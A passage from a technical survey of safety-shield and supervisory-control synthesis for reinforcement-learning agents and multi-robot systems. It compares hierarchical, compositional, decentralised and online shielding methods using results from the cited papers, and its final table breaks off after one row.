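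Ma and Wonham's algorithm works recursively through the tree and handles whole sets of configurations at once. They report that it can design nonblocking supervisors in reasonable time and memory for systems with 10²⁴ or more states. Their book, *Nonblocking supervisory control of state tree structures*, applies the method to two manufacturing benchmarks, the Production Cell and the AIP. Ma and Wonham also describe the resulting controllers as highly comprehensible, even to non-specialists.

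Timers make synthesis harder. Saadatpoor, Ma and Wonham report handling systems with 10¹² or more states using an extended version that includes time, in *Supervisory Control of Timed State Tree Structures*.

A state count alone is a poor measure of how hard a problem is. Eighty independent regions with two states each have 2⁸⁰ configurations, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, but a tool can treat each region separately. Factory components do affect each other, so the reported results are more impressive than this example, but they don't imply that every model of that size is tractable. The tree shortens the description and gives the algorithm a structure to follow, but it doesn't remove any configurations. Whether synthesis is feasible depends on the size of the decision diagrams, which may grow large when regions are tightly coupled.

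### Hierarchical supervisory control

Hierarchical supervisory control reduces the model itself. The designers choose a set of high-level events and erase all the others, and a tool synthesises a supervisor on the simpler high-level model that results. The supervisor then runs alongside the detailed system. Because this method removes detail that nested states would only group, the designers have to prove that the supervisor doesn't need it.

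*Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (Komenda and Masopust, 2022) uses three conditions to ensure that the high-level supervisor is nonblocking and as permissive as one computed on the full model.

The observer property requires that the system can complete every task that the high-level model shows as still possible. Suppose the high-level events for a delivery robot are "leave", "deliver" and "return empty", and the designers have erased "parcel drops". After "leave", the high-level model shows both "deliver" and "return empty" as possible. A supervisor might therefore disable "return empty" to make the robot deliver, but a robot that has dropped its parcel would then be stuck. Making "parcel drops" a high-level event solves the problem.

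Local control consistency requires that whenever an uncontrollable high-level event can follow some erased events, the system can also reach it through uncontrollable erased events alone. Suppose an alarm can go off only after the robot speeds up, and the designers have erased the controllable event "speed up". In the high-level model, no supervisor can prevent the alarm during a trip, so the supervisor may forbid the whole trip. A detailed supervisor would only stop the robot from speeding up.

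Modified observation consistency is needed when the supervisor can't observe every event. It requires that if a detailed sequence of events and a high-level sequence look the same to a high-level observer, then the high-level sequence has a detailed version that looks the same as the original detailed sequence to an observer of the detailed system. Komenda and Masopust prove that checking this condition is PSPACE-hard, and it is an open question whether an algorithm can always decide it. But the condition always holds if every observable event is high-level or every high-level event is observable, and both are easy to check.

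Other researchers have found conditions for related cases. Schmidt, Moor and Perk (2008), in *Nonblocking Hierarchical Control of Decentralized Discrete Event Systems*, identify sufficient conditions for nonblocking control of several subsystems that share events. Moor, Baier and Wittmann (2013), in *Consistent Abstractions for the Purpose of Supervisory Control*, derive alternatives to the observer property.

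Komenda and Masopust tested their method on an existing model of an MRI scanner's patient table. The model has four components and four specifications, which cover vertical movement, horizontal movement, the two together, and the user interface. For each specification, they started with the events it mentions and added others until the conditions held. They then tried smaller sets of events, keeping one only if the controlled system behaved exactly as before.

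| Specification | Detailed model (states) | High-level model | High-level supervisor | Low-level supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vertical movement | 15 | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| horizontal movement | 128 | 128 | 80 | 80 |
| both movements | 1,920 | 320 | 381 | 2,064 |
| user interface | 3,840 | 64 | 3,296 | 211,200 |
| total | | | 3,768 | 213,359 |

A single low-level supervisor for all four specifications has 68,672 states. The four high-level supervisors together have about an eighteenth as many and produce exactly the same behaviour. Splitting the supervisor without abstracting the model would have increased the number of states, since the four low-level supervisors together have more than three times as many as the single one.

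Nearly all of the saving comes from the user interface, where the supervisor shrinks by a factor of 64. For horizontal movement, the high-level supervisor is no smaller than the low-level one.

The evidence on computing time is weaker. For the user interface, Komenda and Masopust hid the events that the specification doesn't mention, although all events in the original model are observable. With those events hidden, the direct computation ran out of memory after an hour and 14 minutes, while the computation through the hierarchy took 14 seconds. With every event observable, the direct computation took only a few seconds. The case therefore doesn't show that the hierarchy speeds up ordinary synthesis, because the difficulty it removed came from hiding events.

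Their procedure also combines the relevant components into one detailed model before abstracting it. This was easy with 3,840 states but would not work if the combined model were too large to build. Schmidt and colleagues reduce the computation by combining subsystems at the high level instead.

Abstraction doesn't always make the model smaller. Wonham and colleagues warn that meeting the required conditions may force designers to put back so much detail that the high-level model becomes larger than the detailed one. Another approach gives components fixed interfaces that must stay valid during synthesis. Researchers have used it on a version of the AIP benchmark with 10²¹ states, but designing such an interface takes considerable experience and knowledge of the system.

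### Searching backwards from forbidden states

A tool can also avoid computing the whole set of safe states. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (Claessen, Kilhamn and colleagues, 2017) adapts a model-checking method that tries to prove a system safe by ruling out one group of dangerous states at a time. The method uses a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true.

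The tool keeps an estimate of the states reachable within one step, two steps and so on. Each estimate may include too many states but never too few. When an estimate contains a forbidden state, the tool looks for states that lead to it:

1. If a controllable event leads to the forbidden state, the tool disables the event there.
2. If an uncontrollable event leads to it, the tool treats the earlier state as forbidden too and continues backwards from there.
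3. If nothing in the previous estimate leads to it, the tool removes the forbidden state from the current estimate.

The tool stops when two neighbouring estimates are identical, which proves the system safe. If the search reaches the initial state through uncontrollable events, no safe supervisor exists.

In one example from Claessen and colleagues, an uncontrollable event leads from location 3 to a forbidden location if y = 2 and x > 2. The tool adds conditions to the two transitions into location 3, so that the system can enter only if the variables make the forbidden step impossible. The output is the original model with a few extra conditions, which engineers may find easier to read than a separate machine. One of the conditions is redundant, because the tool doesn't check whether the dangerous values can ever occur there. They prove that the result is still the most permissive safe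 supervisor.

The experiments compared the method with one based on decision diagrams, with a five-minute limit. The "cat and mouse tower" extends Ramadge and Wonham's maze to several floors and animals. In the "philosophers" problem, neighbours share forks, and each philosopher passes through intermediate states between picking up the first fork and the second. The table gives times in seconds.

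| Problem | New method | Decision diagrams | IISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| tower: 1 floor, 5 cats, 5 mice | 0.09 | 0.007 | 0.13 |
| tower: 3 floors, 3 cats, 3 mice | 1.3 | 1.12 | 0.43 |
| tower: 5 floors, 5 cats, 5 mice | 8.3 | timed out | 0.73 |
| tower: 7 floors, 7 cats, 7 mice | 30.02 | timed out | 0.98 |
| 5 philosophers, 50 intermediate states | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 5 philosophers, 10,000 intermediate states | 0.19 | timed out | 0.12 |
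| factory with a robot and shared resources | 0.72 | 8.1 | 2.3 |

Decision diagrams were faster on the smallest problem but timed out on three of the larger ones. On the philosophers problem, the new method took only about six times as long with 200 times as many intermediate states. The method searches backwards only as far as the last event the supervisor can disable, so it can ignore much of what happens earlier.

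IISC is a related method that also handles integer variables directly. Claessen and colleagues couldn't run it because nobody maintained the program any more, so they took its running times from an earlier publication, which used a different computer. They call the comparison between the two methods inconclusive.

The new method covers only safety. Claessen and colleagues say that this prevents its use in real applications, and that extending it to nonblocking supervisors would not be trivial. Safety is often enough for a shield, provided that every state has at least one allowed action. The algorithm may disable every action in a state and still classify the system as safe, so engineers would have to add that requirement to use it for a shield.

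## Can a shield be split into smaller shields without losing its guarantee?

Engineers can split a shield into smaller ones that together never permit a step into an unsafe state, but the combination may sometimes leave the controller with no permitted action. Several conditions prevent this, but each one either rules out some safe behaviour or requires some of the computation that the split was supposed to save.

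The possible saving is large. If a system has ten components with ten states each, ten separate shields need 10 × 10 = 100 states between them, while a single shield for the whole system needs 10¹⁰, or ten billion. Engineers get this saving for free only if the components don't affect each other. Otherwise they have to decide where to cut:

- By requirement, with one shield for each rule, such as one for collisions and one for the battery. Each shield leaves out the variables that its rule doesn't mention.
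- By region, with one shield for each part of the state space, such as each room of a warehouse.
- By agent, with one shield for each robot.

A statechart's orthogonal regions are also natural places to split a shield. The warehouse robot's six regions have 18 substates in total, which combine into 648 configurations. But several of those regions restrict the same motors, and shields that restrict the same action can conflict.

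### Two correct shields that leave no action

Suppose a robot has to go from a hall through a one-way passage to a junction. At each step it can wait or go forward. A light is red when a forklift will cross the junction in the next step, and the light can change at any time. The robot has to follow two rules. It must leave the passage one step after entering, because the passage is a fire exit, and it must not enter the junction when the light is red. The table gives the actions that a separate shield for each rule permits.

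| State | Fire-exit shield | Junction shield | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| hall | wait, go | wait, go | wait, go |
| passage, green light | go | wait, go | go |
| passage, red light | go | wait | none |

Each shield is correct for its own rule. In the fire-exit shield's model, the robot can always go forward because there are no forklifts, and in the junction shield's model, it can always wait because there is no time limit. But when both shields run, the robot can enter the passage, meet a red light and have no permitted action.

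A single shield for both rules would block "go" in the hall because it can lead to the last state, where both actions break a rule. Neither small shield blocks it, because each is the most permissive shield for its own rule. Modular supervisors can block each other in a similar way, but their system can at least halt without breaking a safety rule.

Shields can't conflict if they share a fallback, an action that every shield permits in every reachable state. For example, shields that only set upper limits on the robot's speed never conflict, because braking satisfies all of them. The conflict in the passage arises because one rule requires movement and the other forbids it.

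### Shields for separate regions

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) first computed a single shield for all the robots sharing a grid, but on their maps synthesis failed with more than two robots. They then used a common fallback, giving each block of cells its own shield, which they call factored shielding.

Splitting a shield reduces the number of states because each smaller shield ignores the exact positions of robots outside its block. For example, four robots on a 9 × 9 grid have 81⁴, or about 43 million, joint positions. The shield for a 3 × 3 block only has to record which of the nine cells each robot occupies, or that the robot is outside the block. That gives at most 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations per block, and 90,000 for all nine blocks.

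A robot can cross from one block to another only if the shields of both blocks allow the move. Otherwise it stays where it is. The safety game for each block accounts for such refusals, so a second robot can't enter a cell until the first has left it. Staying in place is therefore always safe, which means every robot always has an allowed action.

On four maps with two robots, the single shield and the factored shields both prevented all collisions, but the robots needed 4 to 17% more steps with the factored shields. On one map, the average reward fell from 73.9 to 38.0. Two further tests used four robots, which were too many for a single shield. With factored shields, there were no collisions in 20,000 training episodes, compared with about 207 in one test and 14,419 in the other without shields.

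The method requires robots that can stop immediately, which the corridor robot can't do at speed 3. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) point out in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that the method also helps only if few robots meet in one place. If ten robots may enter the same block, its shield must cover up to 10¹⁰ combinations.

*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) presents a variant that addresses the delays at the borders. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan found that robots get stuck there because neither shield has information about the other side, so the shields reject safe moves. In their method, the shields of nearby robots merge and separate as the robots move. According to Brorholt and colleagues, these shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they don't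 guarantee safety indefinitely.

### A split under partial observation

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits the state space for a single agent that can't observe its exact state. The shields have to track the set of states the agent could be in, so even a model with a few hundred states can be too large. In Obstacle, one of the test problems, an agent has to reach the exit of a grid that contains traps. Each move takes it one or two cells, and it can observe only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or on an ordinary cell.

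The method has five steps:

1. The engineers divide the states into parts, such as the four quadrants of the grid. Together the parts must cover every state.
2. They add to each part all the states outside it that the agent can reach in one move. In these interface states the submodel stops: whatever the agent does, it stays there, because the neighbouring submodel covers what happens next.
3. Each submodel gets its own specification. It has to avoid every trap it contains, including those among its interface states. If it doesn't contain the exit, its target is the interface states that lead towards the exit.
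4. A tool computes a shield for each submodel. It can do this in parallel.
5. While the agent is running, each shield receives the part of the set of possible states that lies in its own submodel. The agent may take only actions that all the shields permit.

In symbols, if B is the set of states the agent could be in, Bᵢ the part of it in submodel i, and νᵢ the shield for that submodel, the permitted actions are

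ν(B) = ν₁(B₁) ∩ ν₂(B₂) ∩ … ∩ νₙ(Bₙ).

Dividing the grid reduces the number of sets of states, but not the total number of states. Obstacle(16) has 257 states, and the size given for its submodels is 101, so four overlapping submodels can hold up to 404 states. A model with 257 states has about 2²⁵⁷ sets of states, while four models with 101 states have about 4 × 2¹⁰¹ in total. Few of these sets can occur, but the difference explains why several overlapping models can be easier to solve than one. With full observation, synthesis takes time linear in the size of the game, so cutting one agent's grid into quadrants would save very little.

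### Can the agent run out of actions at a border?

Carr and colleagues prove that no sequence of permitted actions leads to an unsafe state. At each step, they take an action that all the shields permit and show that none of its possible outcomes is unsafe. They don't show that such an action exists. If the shields have no permitted action in common, the theorem is still true, but only because there are no actions for it to apply to.

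The set of permitted actions can be empty when the agent doesn't know which side of a border it is on. Suppose it could be in a cell on the left, where only "up" is safe, or in a cell on the right, where only "down" is safe. The two cells' shields then have no permitted action in common. A single shield would have kept the agent out of this situation because it would have considered both cells together.

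The corridor robot can have the same problem even though it knows its exact state. Suppose one shield covers distances 2 to 9 from the wall and another covers distances 0 and 1. At distance 6 and speed 2, the learned controller proposes to accelerate, which would take the robot to distance 3 at speed 3. If the robot then brakes as hard as it can, it reaches distance 1 at speed 2. In the far submodel this is an interface state, not a collision, so the far shield permits the acceleration. But distance 1 at speed 2 is one of the robot's lost states, so the near shield has no safe action to choose from. A single shield covering all ten distances would have blocked the acceleration.

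Carr and colleagues also extend submodels to include the states from which the agent can enter them. This doesn't solve the robot's problem. The near shield would then cover distance 3 at speed 3, but no action can keep the robot safe from there, and the shield still wouldn't cover the earlier state in which the robot accelerated.

A tool could fix this by treating an interface state as unsafe whenever it lies outside the neighbour's winning region. In the corridor, the near submodel's losing states are distance 1 at speeds 2 and 3. With those states marked as unsafe, distances 2 and 3 at speed 3 become losing states in the far submodel, and its shield blocks the acceleration. A single computation on the whole model finds the same four losing states. If an agent can cross a border in both directions, the tool has to repeat the calculation for both sides until neither winning region changes.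 With full observation, this always gives the same winning region as a single computation. It doesn't settle the case in which the agent may be on either side of a border.

In the experiments by Carr and colleagues, agents with split shields never violated the specification, during or after learning. Agents without a shield committed an average of 3,153 violations during learning and 1,023 afterwards. These results suggest that the gap caused no violations in the problems they tested. However, the agents in those problems carry no speed from one step to the next, so they are less likely than the corridor robot to cross a border into a state that is already lost. During learning, agents succeeded in 75% of their runs with split shields and 90% with a single shield. After learning, they succeeded in 95% with either.

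### How much larger are the models?

Carr and colleagues tested Obstacle and three other problems. In Refuel, a rover with limited energy and noisy sensors crosses a grid. In Evade, the agent has to escape from a faster robot, and in Intercept, it has to catch one. They split the problems by hand, dividing Obstacle and Refuel into four quadrants and Evade and Intercept into 16 submodels, one for each combination of the agent's quadrant and the other robot's. The time limit was 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

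| Problem | States, single model | Time, single shield | States, submodel | Time, split shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacle(8) | 65 | 18 s | 37 | 5 s |
| Obstacle(10) | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Obstacle(16) | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle(20) | 401 | timed out | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel(6,8) | 270 | 6 s | 101 | 6 s |
| Refuel(8,10) | 641 | 109 s | 270 | 24 s |
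| Refuel(10,12) | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |
| Refuel(16,18) | 4,609 | timed out | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Evade(6,2) | 4,232 | 142 s | 1,833 | 120 s |
| Evade(8,2) | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Evade(10,2) | 16,391 | timed out | 7,121 | 1,609 s |
| Evade(16,2) | not known | timed out | 14,501 | 9,601 s |
| Intercept(7,1) | 4,705 | 116 s | 2,501 | 32 s |
| Intercept(10,1) | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
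| Intercept(16,1) | 49,235 | timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

Carr and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that their method works in environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than other state-of-the-art model-based methods can handle. For Obstacle, the largest model of known size that the split method solved is 1.6 times the size of the largest that a single shield could cover. The ratio is 3.8 for Refuel, 1.6 for Evade and 5.1 for Intercept. A ratio above 100 appears only between different problems, such as Intercept(16,1) and Obstacle(16).

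Evade(16,2) is the only possible exception, because the tool couldn't finish building the single model. If the first number is the width of the grid, as it is in Obstacle, two robots have 256² = 65,536 joint positions. The smaller versions of Evade have between 1.6 and 3.3 states per joint position. At those ratios, Evade(16,2) would have at most about 214,000 states, roughly 20 times as many as the largest version that a single shield could cover.

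The evidence that splitting saves time is stronger. For the largest version of each problem that both methods solved, the split method was 4 to 7 times faster. It was at least 116 times faster for Refuel(16,18), where the single computation hadn't finished after 100,000 seconds. Splitting took longer for the smallest Obstacle grid.

### One shield per agent

Robots in a team may be unable to communicate reliably while they work, so each needs a list of permitted actions that it can use without asking the others. Separate lists can exclude safe behaviour even in very small examples. Suppose two robots stand on opposite sides of a narrow doorway, and each can go or wait. Only both going at once is unsafe, so a single shield for the pair permits the other three combinations. Separate lists can't permit exactly those three, because if "go" is on both lists, both robots may go at once.

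The most cautious solution is to list only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, but then both robots wait forever. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) introduced a less restrictive method, which is summarised in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026). It takes a finished central shield, starts from one safe combination in each state, and adds actions to the robots' lists as long as every resulting combination stays safe. In the doorway example, it could start with both robots waiting and add "go" to the first robot's list. It then couldn't add "go" to the second robot's list, so two of the three safe combinations would remain. The robots no longer need to communicate, but the central shield must still be synthesised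 first.

When each shield restricts only its own robot, they can't contradict each other as the fire-exit and junction shields do. If every shield lists at least one action and the robots can carry out any combination of listed actions, the team always has a permitted combination. But a robot may have no safe list without some assumption about the other robots.

### Assumptions in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues use a line of cars to show when local shields don't exist. Every car except the front one has a learned controller, which observes its car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between the two cars. Once a second, it chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s². The distance must stay above 0 and below 200 metres, and two cars that touch stop permanently.

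A car in the middle can't guarantee its distance to the car ahead, because the car behind might crash into it and bring it to a standstill. Observing the car behind wouldn't help, since the middle car can't control it. But a local shield does exist under the assumption that the car behind won't crash into the middle car, which the shield of the car behind guarantees.

This is an example of assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the proof for one component may rely on properties that other components guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues number the agents from 1 to n and give each a safety requirement φᵢ, so that all the requirements together imply the global one. The tool then computes the shield for agent i in three stages:

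1. It removes from the model all behaviour that the most permissive shield for φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁ would block.
2. It reduces the remaining model to what agent i can observe. An observation counts as safe only if every state that fits it is safe.
3. It computes a shield for φᵢ on this smaller model.

Agent 1 relies on nothing, agent 2 relies only on agent 1, and so on. Brorholt and colleagues prove that the local shields together enforce the global requirement if they are compatible, meaning that they permit at least one joint action in every state. Carr and colleagues leave this condition out of their theorem.

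The order prevents circular arguments. In the doorway example, one could argue that the first robot may go because the second will wait, and that the second may go because the first will wait. Each argument is valid given its assumption, but if both robots go, they collide. With an order, the first robot might guarantee that it always waits, leaving the second free to go or wait. This is safe, but the first robot can never go through the doorway.

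The saving in computation is substantial. If speeds take the 16 even values from −10 to 20 m/s and distances are whole metres, one car's local model has about 51,000 states, the joint model for three cars has about 162 million, and the one for ten cars has about 5 × 10³². Brorholt and colleagues started to compute a single shield for three cars, but stopped it after 12 hours with less than 3% done. They then lowered the maximum distance from 200 to 50 metres to make the comparison possible:

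| Case | Single shield | Local shields |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cars, distances up to 50 m | 78 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 3 cars, distances up to 200 m | stopped after 12 hours | 6.5 seconds |
| 10 cars, distances up to 200 m | not attempted | 6.5 seconds |
| chemical plant with 10 units | not attempted | less than 1 second |

Local synthesis takes no longer for ten cars than for three because all the cars have the same local problem. The tool solves it once and copies the resulting shield to every car. Ten different vehicles would need ten computations, so the time would grow with the number of vehicles, but not exponentially.

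The chemical plant consists of ten connected tanks that supply two consumers. No tank may overflow, and the last two must never run empty. The ninth tank can't meet this requirement alone, because its outside supplier delivers less than its consumer may demand. The engineers therefore require that none of the ten tanks runs empty. This makes the local shields possible, but it is stricter than the original requirement, which allows the first eight tanks to run empty.

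Nobody has measured how much splitting the shield reduces permissiveness in these examples, because the full problems were too large for a single shield. For the ten cars, the best controllers with local shields had an average cost of 26,435, where a lower cost means driving closer together. A controller trained without a shield reached 16,854, but it drove so close that it risked crashing. The difference between these figures combines the effect of enforcing safety with the effect of splitting the shield.

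Brorholt and colleagues chose the requirements by hand and call finding them "an art". Both examples had a natural order, from the back of the line to the front in one and from the suppliers to the consumers in the other. Robots that move freely around a warehouse may not have such an order.

### Checking all the obligations together

Adalat and colleagues replace the order with a joint check. They give each agent an obligation and call the full set a contract. Each agent may rely on all the others, including those that rely on it. This is sound because the tool accepts a contract only after checking all its obligations together.

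The check is a safety game in which each agent must have a non-empty list of actions, and every combination of listed actions must keep the system in the winning region. An ordinary safety game requires only one safe joint action in each state. A state with no such lists is lost, so the tool removes it and continues backwards from there. An accepted contract therefore can't lead to an empty list later, unlike the shields for the passage. To use the lists without communication, each agent must also be able to work out its own list from what it has observed.

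In one example, two robots stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. Until someone reaches the goal, a runner that has entered a doorway must always have a way back. Without assumptions about the holders, either might step off its plate at any time, so the runner's shield has to keep it out of both doorways. If the holders are obliged to stay on their plates until the goal is reached, the runner may cross.

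Adalat and colleagues found that for three of the six test problems, including this one, no set of separate shields could enforce the specification without such obligations. In a warehouse problem, an unloaded robot must not block one carrying a requested shelf. In some reachable states, the unloaded robot has no action that is safe against everything the other might do, so its list of safe actions can become empty.

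The tool also searches for the obligations, which Brorholt and colleagues had to choose by hand. In the largest problems it considered up to 12,001 combinations and accepted up to 390. During training, a selection algorithm switches between accepted contracts to find one that gives a high reward. It switches only between episodes, and every accepted contract is safe, so the search doesn't compromise safety.

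The joint check needs the full state space, multiplied by the states of an automaton for each obligation. For six corridor robots with 40 states each, whose obligations each need two non-error automaton states, that is 40⁶ × 2⁶, or about 262 billion combinations. This method therefore gives each robot a small list at run time but does not reduce state explosion during synthesis. The ordered method avoids the joint state space, but it needs a fixed order and imposes stricter requirements.

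### Agents with a limited view

Local shields become less reliable when agents can observe only their immediate surroundings. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured how often such shields leave a robot with no permitted action, which they record as a shield failure. Each robot tracks which states of a global shield fit its observations so far, and it may take an action only if all of those states permit it.

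They compared a permissive specification, whose rules depend on what the robots observe, with a cautious one that applies the same rule regardless. The table gives results for robots that choose at random among their permitted actions. The view radius is the number of cells a robot can see in each direction.

| Robots and grid | View radius | Permissive: shield failure | Permissive: all reach their targets | Cautious: all reach their targets |
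|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 robots, 4 × 4 | 0 | 32.5% | 29.5% | 4.6% |
| 2 robots, 4 × 4 | 1 | 0% | 90.6% | 5.5% |
| 2 robots, 4 × 4 | 2 | 0% | 92.9% | 5.1% |
| 3 robots, 3 × 3 | 1 | 36.3% | 29.2% | 1.7% |
| 3 robots, 4 × 4 | 1 | 41.4% | 25.6% | 0.6% |
| 3 robots, 4 × 4 | 2 | 2.2% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

Robots with either shield never collided, while robots without a shield collided in 73 to 99% of runs. The cautious shield never failed, but it mostly kept the robots still. The permissive shield was far more useful, but with a short view it left three robots without a permitted action in more than a third of runs. These grids are unusually crowded (nine of the 16 cells on the 4 × 4 grid are obstacles), so failures may be much rarer in an open warehouse.

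For three robots on the larger grid, seeing one cell further reduced failures from 41.4% to 2.2%. Better sensors may therefore improve a split shield more than a better synthesis algorithm would. Engineers can also look for failures before deployment. Yang and Yoshida pass the shielded system to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates the lowest and highest probability of a shield failure over all possible controllers. A highest probability of zero rules out empty lists in the model, but PRISM has to analyse the joint model of all the robots to calculate it.

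## Can a shield avoid enumerating the full state space?

A shield can be proven safe without listing every state of the system. Some methods compute the shield on a smaller model or examine only the states the system could reach soon. Others replace the table of states with a formula, a short program or a tested emergency manoeuvre. These methods can save far more than splitting a shield does, but they vary in what they prove and in how often they block a safe action.

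### Fewer variables and better coordinates

The simplest way to shrink a model is to leave out variables that have no effect on safety. Brorholt and colleagues lost nothing by leaving out the cart's position and speed in their pole-balancing example, because neither appears in the equations for the pole's angle and angular velocity. The learned controller still observes all four variables and learns to keep the cart near its starting point. If the pole's motion depended on the cart's speed, a shield that omitted it would have to allow for every possible speed at every step and would block more actions.

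The choice of coordinates also matters, because a rectangular grid works badly if the system moves diagonally across its cells or if the border between safe and lost states is curved. Brorholt and colleagues illustrate this with a point that circles a disc-shaped obstacle and never hits it if it starts outside. On a coarse grid of horizontal and vertical positions, every cell eventually contains some point that moves into a cell already marked as lost, so no safe cell remains. The point's distance from the centre never changes, so on a grid of angle and distance, no safe cell leads to an unsafe one.

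Their bouncing ball shows how large the saving can be. Every 0.1 seconds, a learned controller may hit the ball downwards, but only if the ball is at least 4 metres high. The ball loses a random amount of energy at each bounce. The shield must keep it bouncing, and the controller tries to do so with as few hits as possible. For a ball of mass 1 at height p and velocity v, the mechanical energy is

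E = 9.81p + v²/2.

The ball's energy stays constant in free fall. For example, a ball falling at 3 m/s from a height of 7 metres has an energy of 68.67 + 4.5 = 73.17. A tenth of a second later it is at 6.651 metres, falling at 3.981 m/s, and its energy is still 73.17. So on a grid of energy and velocity, the ball stays in the same energy band until it bounces or the controller hits it.

The danger is also easier to describe using energy. A ball with an energy below 9.81 × 4 = 39.24 can't reach 4 metres again, so the controller can never hit it and each bounce brings it closer to stopping. This limit is a straight line on a grid of energy and velocity, but on a grid of height p and velocity v it is the curve p = 4 − v²/19.62, which only small cells can follow closely.

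The shield still needs a second variable, because it has to determine whether the ball is high enough to hit. Energy and velocity together determine the height. When Brorholt and colleagues instead used energy and height, which leave open whether the ball is rising or falling, they found that every cell was unsafe.

To compute the transitions from a cell in the new coordinates, the tool converts the cell back to the original coordinates, applies the system's dynamics, converts the result to the new coordinates and records which cells it touches. The ordinary synthesis algorithm then builds the shield from these transitions. During operation, the shield converts each measurement to the new coordinates and looks up the matching cell.

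| System | New variables | Cells before | Cells after | Synthesis before | Synthesis after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| satellite | angle, distance from the centre | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| bouncing ball | energy, velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| pole on a cart | angle, adjusted angular velocity | 900 | 400 | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |

The ratios are approximate, because Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes by eye so that the shields in each pair looked similar.

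The researchers had no law of physics to guide their choice of coordinates for the pole, so they started with a 20 × 20 grid. The grid was too coarse to produce a shield, and they stopped the synthesis after three rounds. They then fitted a cubic curve through the middle of the region that still counted as safe, and measured angular velocity relative to that curve. The curve was a guess, and a bad guess would at worst leave the tool with no safe cells. It can't make the shield unsafe, because the tool still runs the full synthesis in the new coordinates.

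Better coordinates can also make a shield less restrictive. In the satellite example, a controller that had to reach as many destinations as possible scored 1.12 without a shield, 0.79 with the original shield and 1.50 with the new one. One likely reason for the original shield's low score is that its grid marked as unsafe a large area around the central obstacle that the satellite could safely pass through.

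### What sampling leaves unproved

Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield computed in the new coordinates is also safe in the original ones, provided their tool has found every possible transition between cells. The tool samples points from each cell and records where they lead. Every transition it finds is real, but it may miss some, so the shield is guaranteed to be safe only with respect to those it finds.

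Suppose one in a thousand points in a cell leads to a lost state. If the tool picks 16 points at random, it has a 98% chance of missing all the dangerous ones. The shield could then allow an action that leads to a violation. A full proof requires an analysis that covers every point in the cell, and this analysis took 41 hours for the ball's original grid.

Changing coordinates might make the full analysis practical. At the same time per cell as before, 650 cells would take about three minutes, but the analysis would probably take longer because rectangular cells in the new coordinates have curved edges in the original ones. Even then, the proof would cover only the moments when the controller acts, so a satellite could still clip the edge of an obstacle between steps.

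### Looking only at the near future

According to Corsi and colleagues, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, addresses cases where computing a shield for every state would take too long. Its method analyses only the states the system can reach within a fixed number of steps, and does so while the system is running. The corridor robot has three actions, so it can reach at most 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 states within three steps, however long the corridor is.

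The shield has to look far enough ahead, though. At distance 6 and speed 2, accelerating makes a collision unavoidable, but if the robot then brakes, it doesn't hit the wall until the third step. A shield that looks only two steps ahead therefore allows the action.

A horizon of three steps is always enough in this corridor, because the full synthesis removed all the lost states in two rounds and the proposed action adds one more step. Each round finds the states that lead to a violation one step later than those found in the previous round. Engineers don't know the number of rounds for a system too large for full synthesis, so they need to justify the horizon another way, such as by the longest time the robot could take to stop. A vehicle that needs five seconds to stop and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds would require a horizon of about 50 steps. With three actions, there are 3⁵⁰, or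 about 7 × 10²³, possible sequences, although many may lead to the same states.

The probabilistic shields of Könighofer and colleagues also suit this approach because they limit risk over a fixed number of steps, so they require risk values only for the states the system can reach within those steps.

### Combining ready-made shields during operation

Corsi and colleagues divide the work of building a shield between design and operation. They tested their dynamic shields on a simulated robot that drives through unknown terrain and can see obstacles up to one unit away in each direction. On the coarsest grid, the visible square has 20 × 20 = 400 cells, each of which may or may not contain an obstacle. Preparing a shield for every possible arrangement would require solving 2⁴⁰⁰ (about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰) safety games.

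The tool instead computes 400 shields, each of which avoids an obstacle in one particular cell. During operation, it combines them in two steps:

1. It selects the shields for the cells in which the robot sees an obstacle, and keeps only the actions that all of them allow.
2. It removes every state that has no allowed action left, together with the actions that could lead there, and repeats this until nothing changes.

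Step 1 alone can leave the robot without an action, as happened with the fire-exit and junction shields. Step 2 prevents this.

Corsi and colleagues prove that the result is the most permissive shield for all the visible obstacles together. Any shield that avoids all of them must also avoid each one separately, so it can't allow an action that step 1 removed. Step 2 can therefore ignore those actions, which makes it faster than computing a shield from scratch. When the tool uses a grid, the shield is the most permissive only at that grid's resolution.

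The table shows how long the preparation took Corsi and colleagues on a personal computer. The number of states is an estimate based on the grid, which covers two position variables and the robot's heading.

| Cell width | Heading interval | States in view, about | Building the model | Computing the shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 rad | 8,400 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
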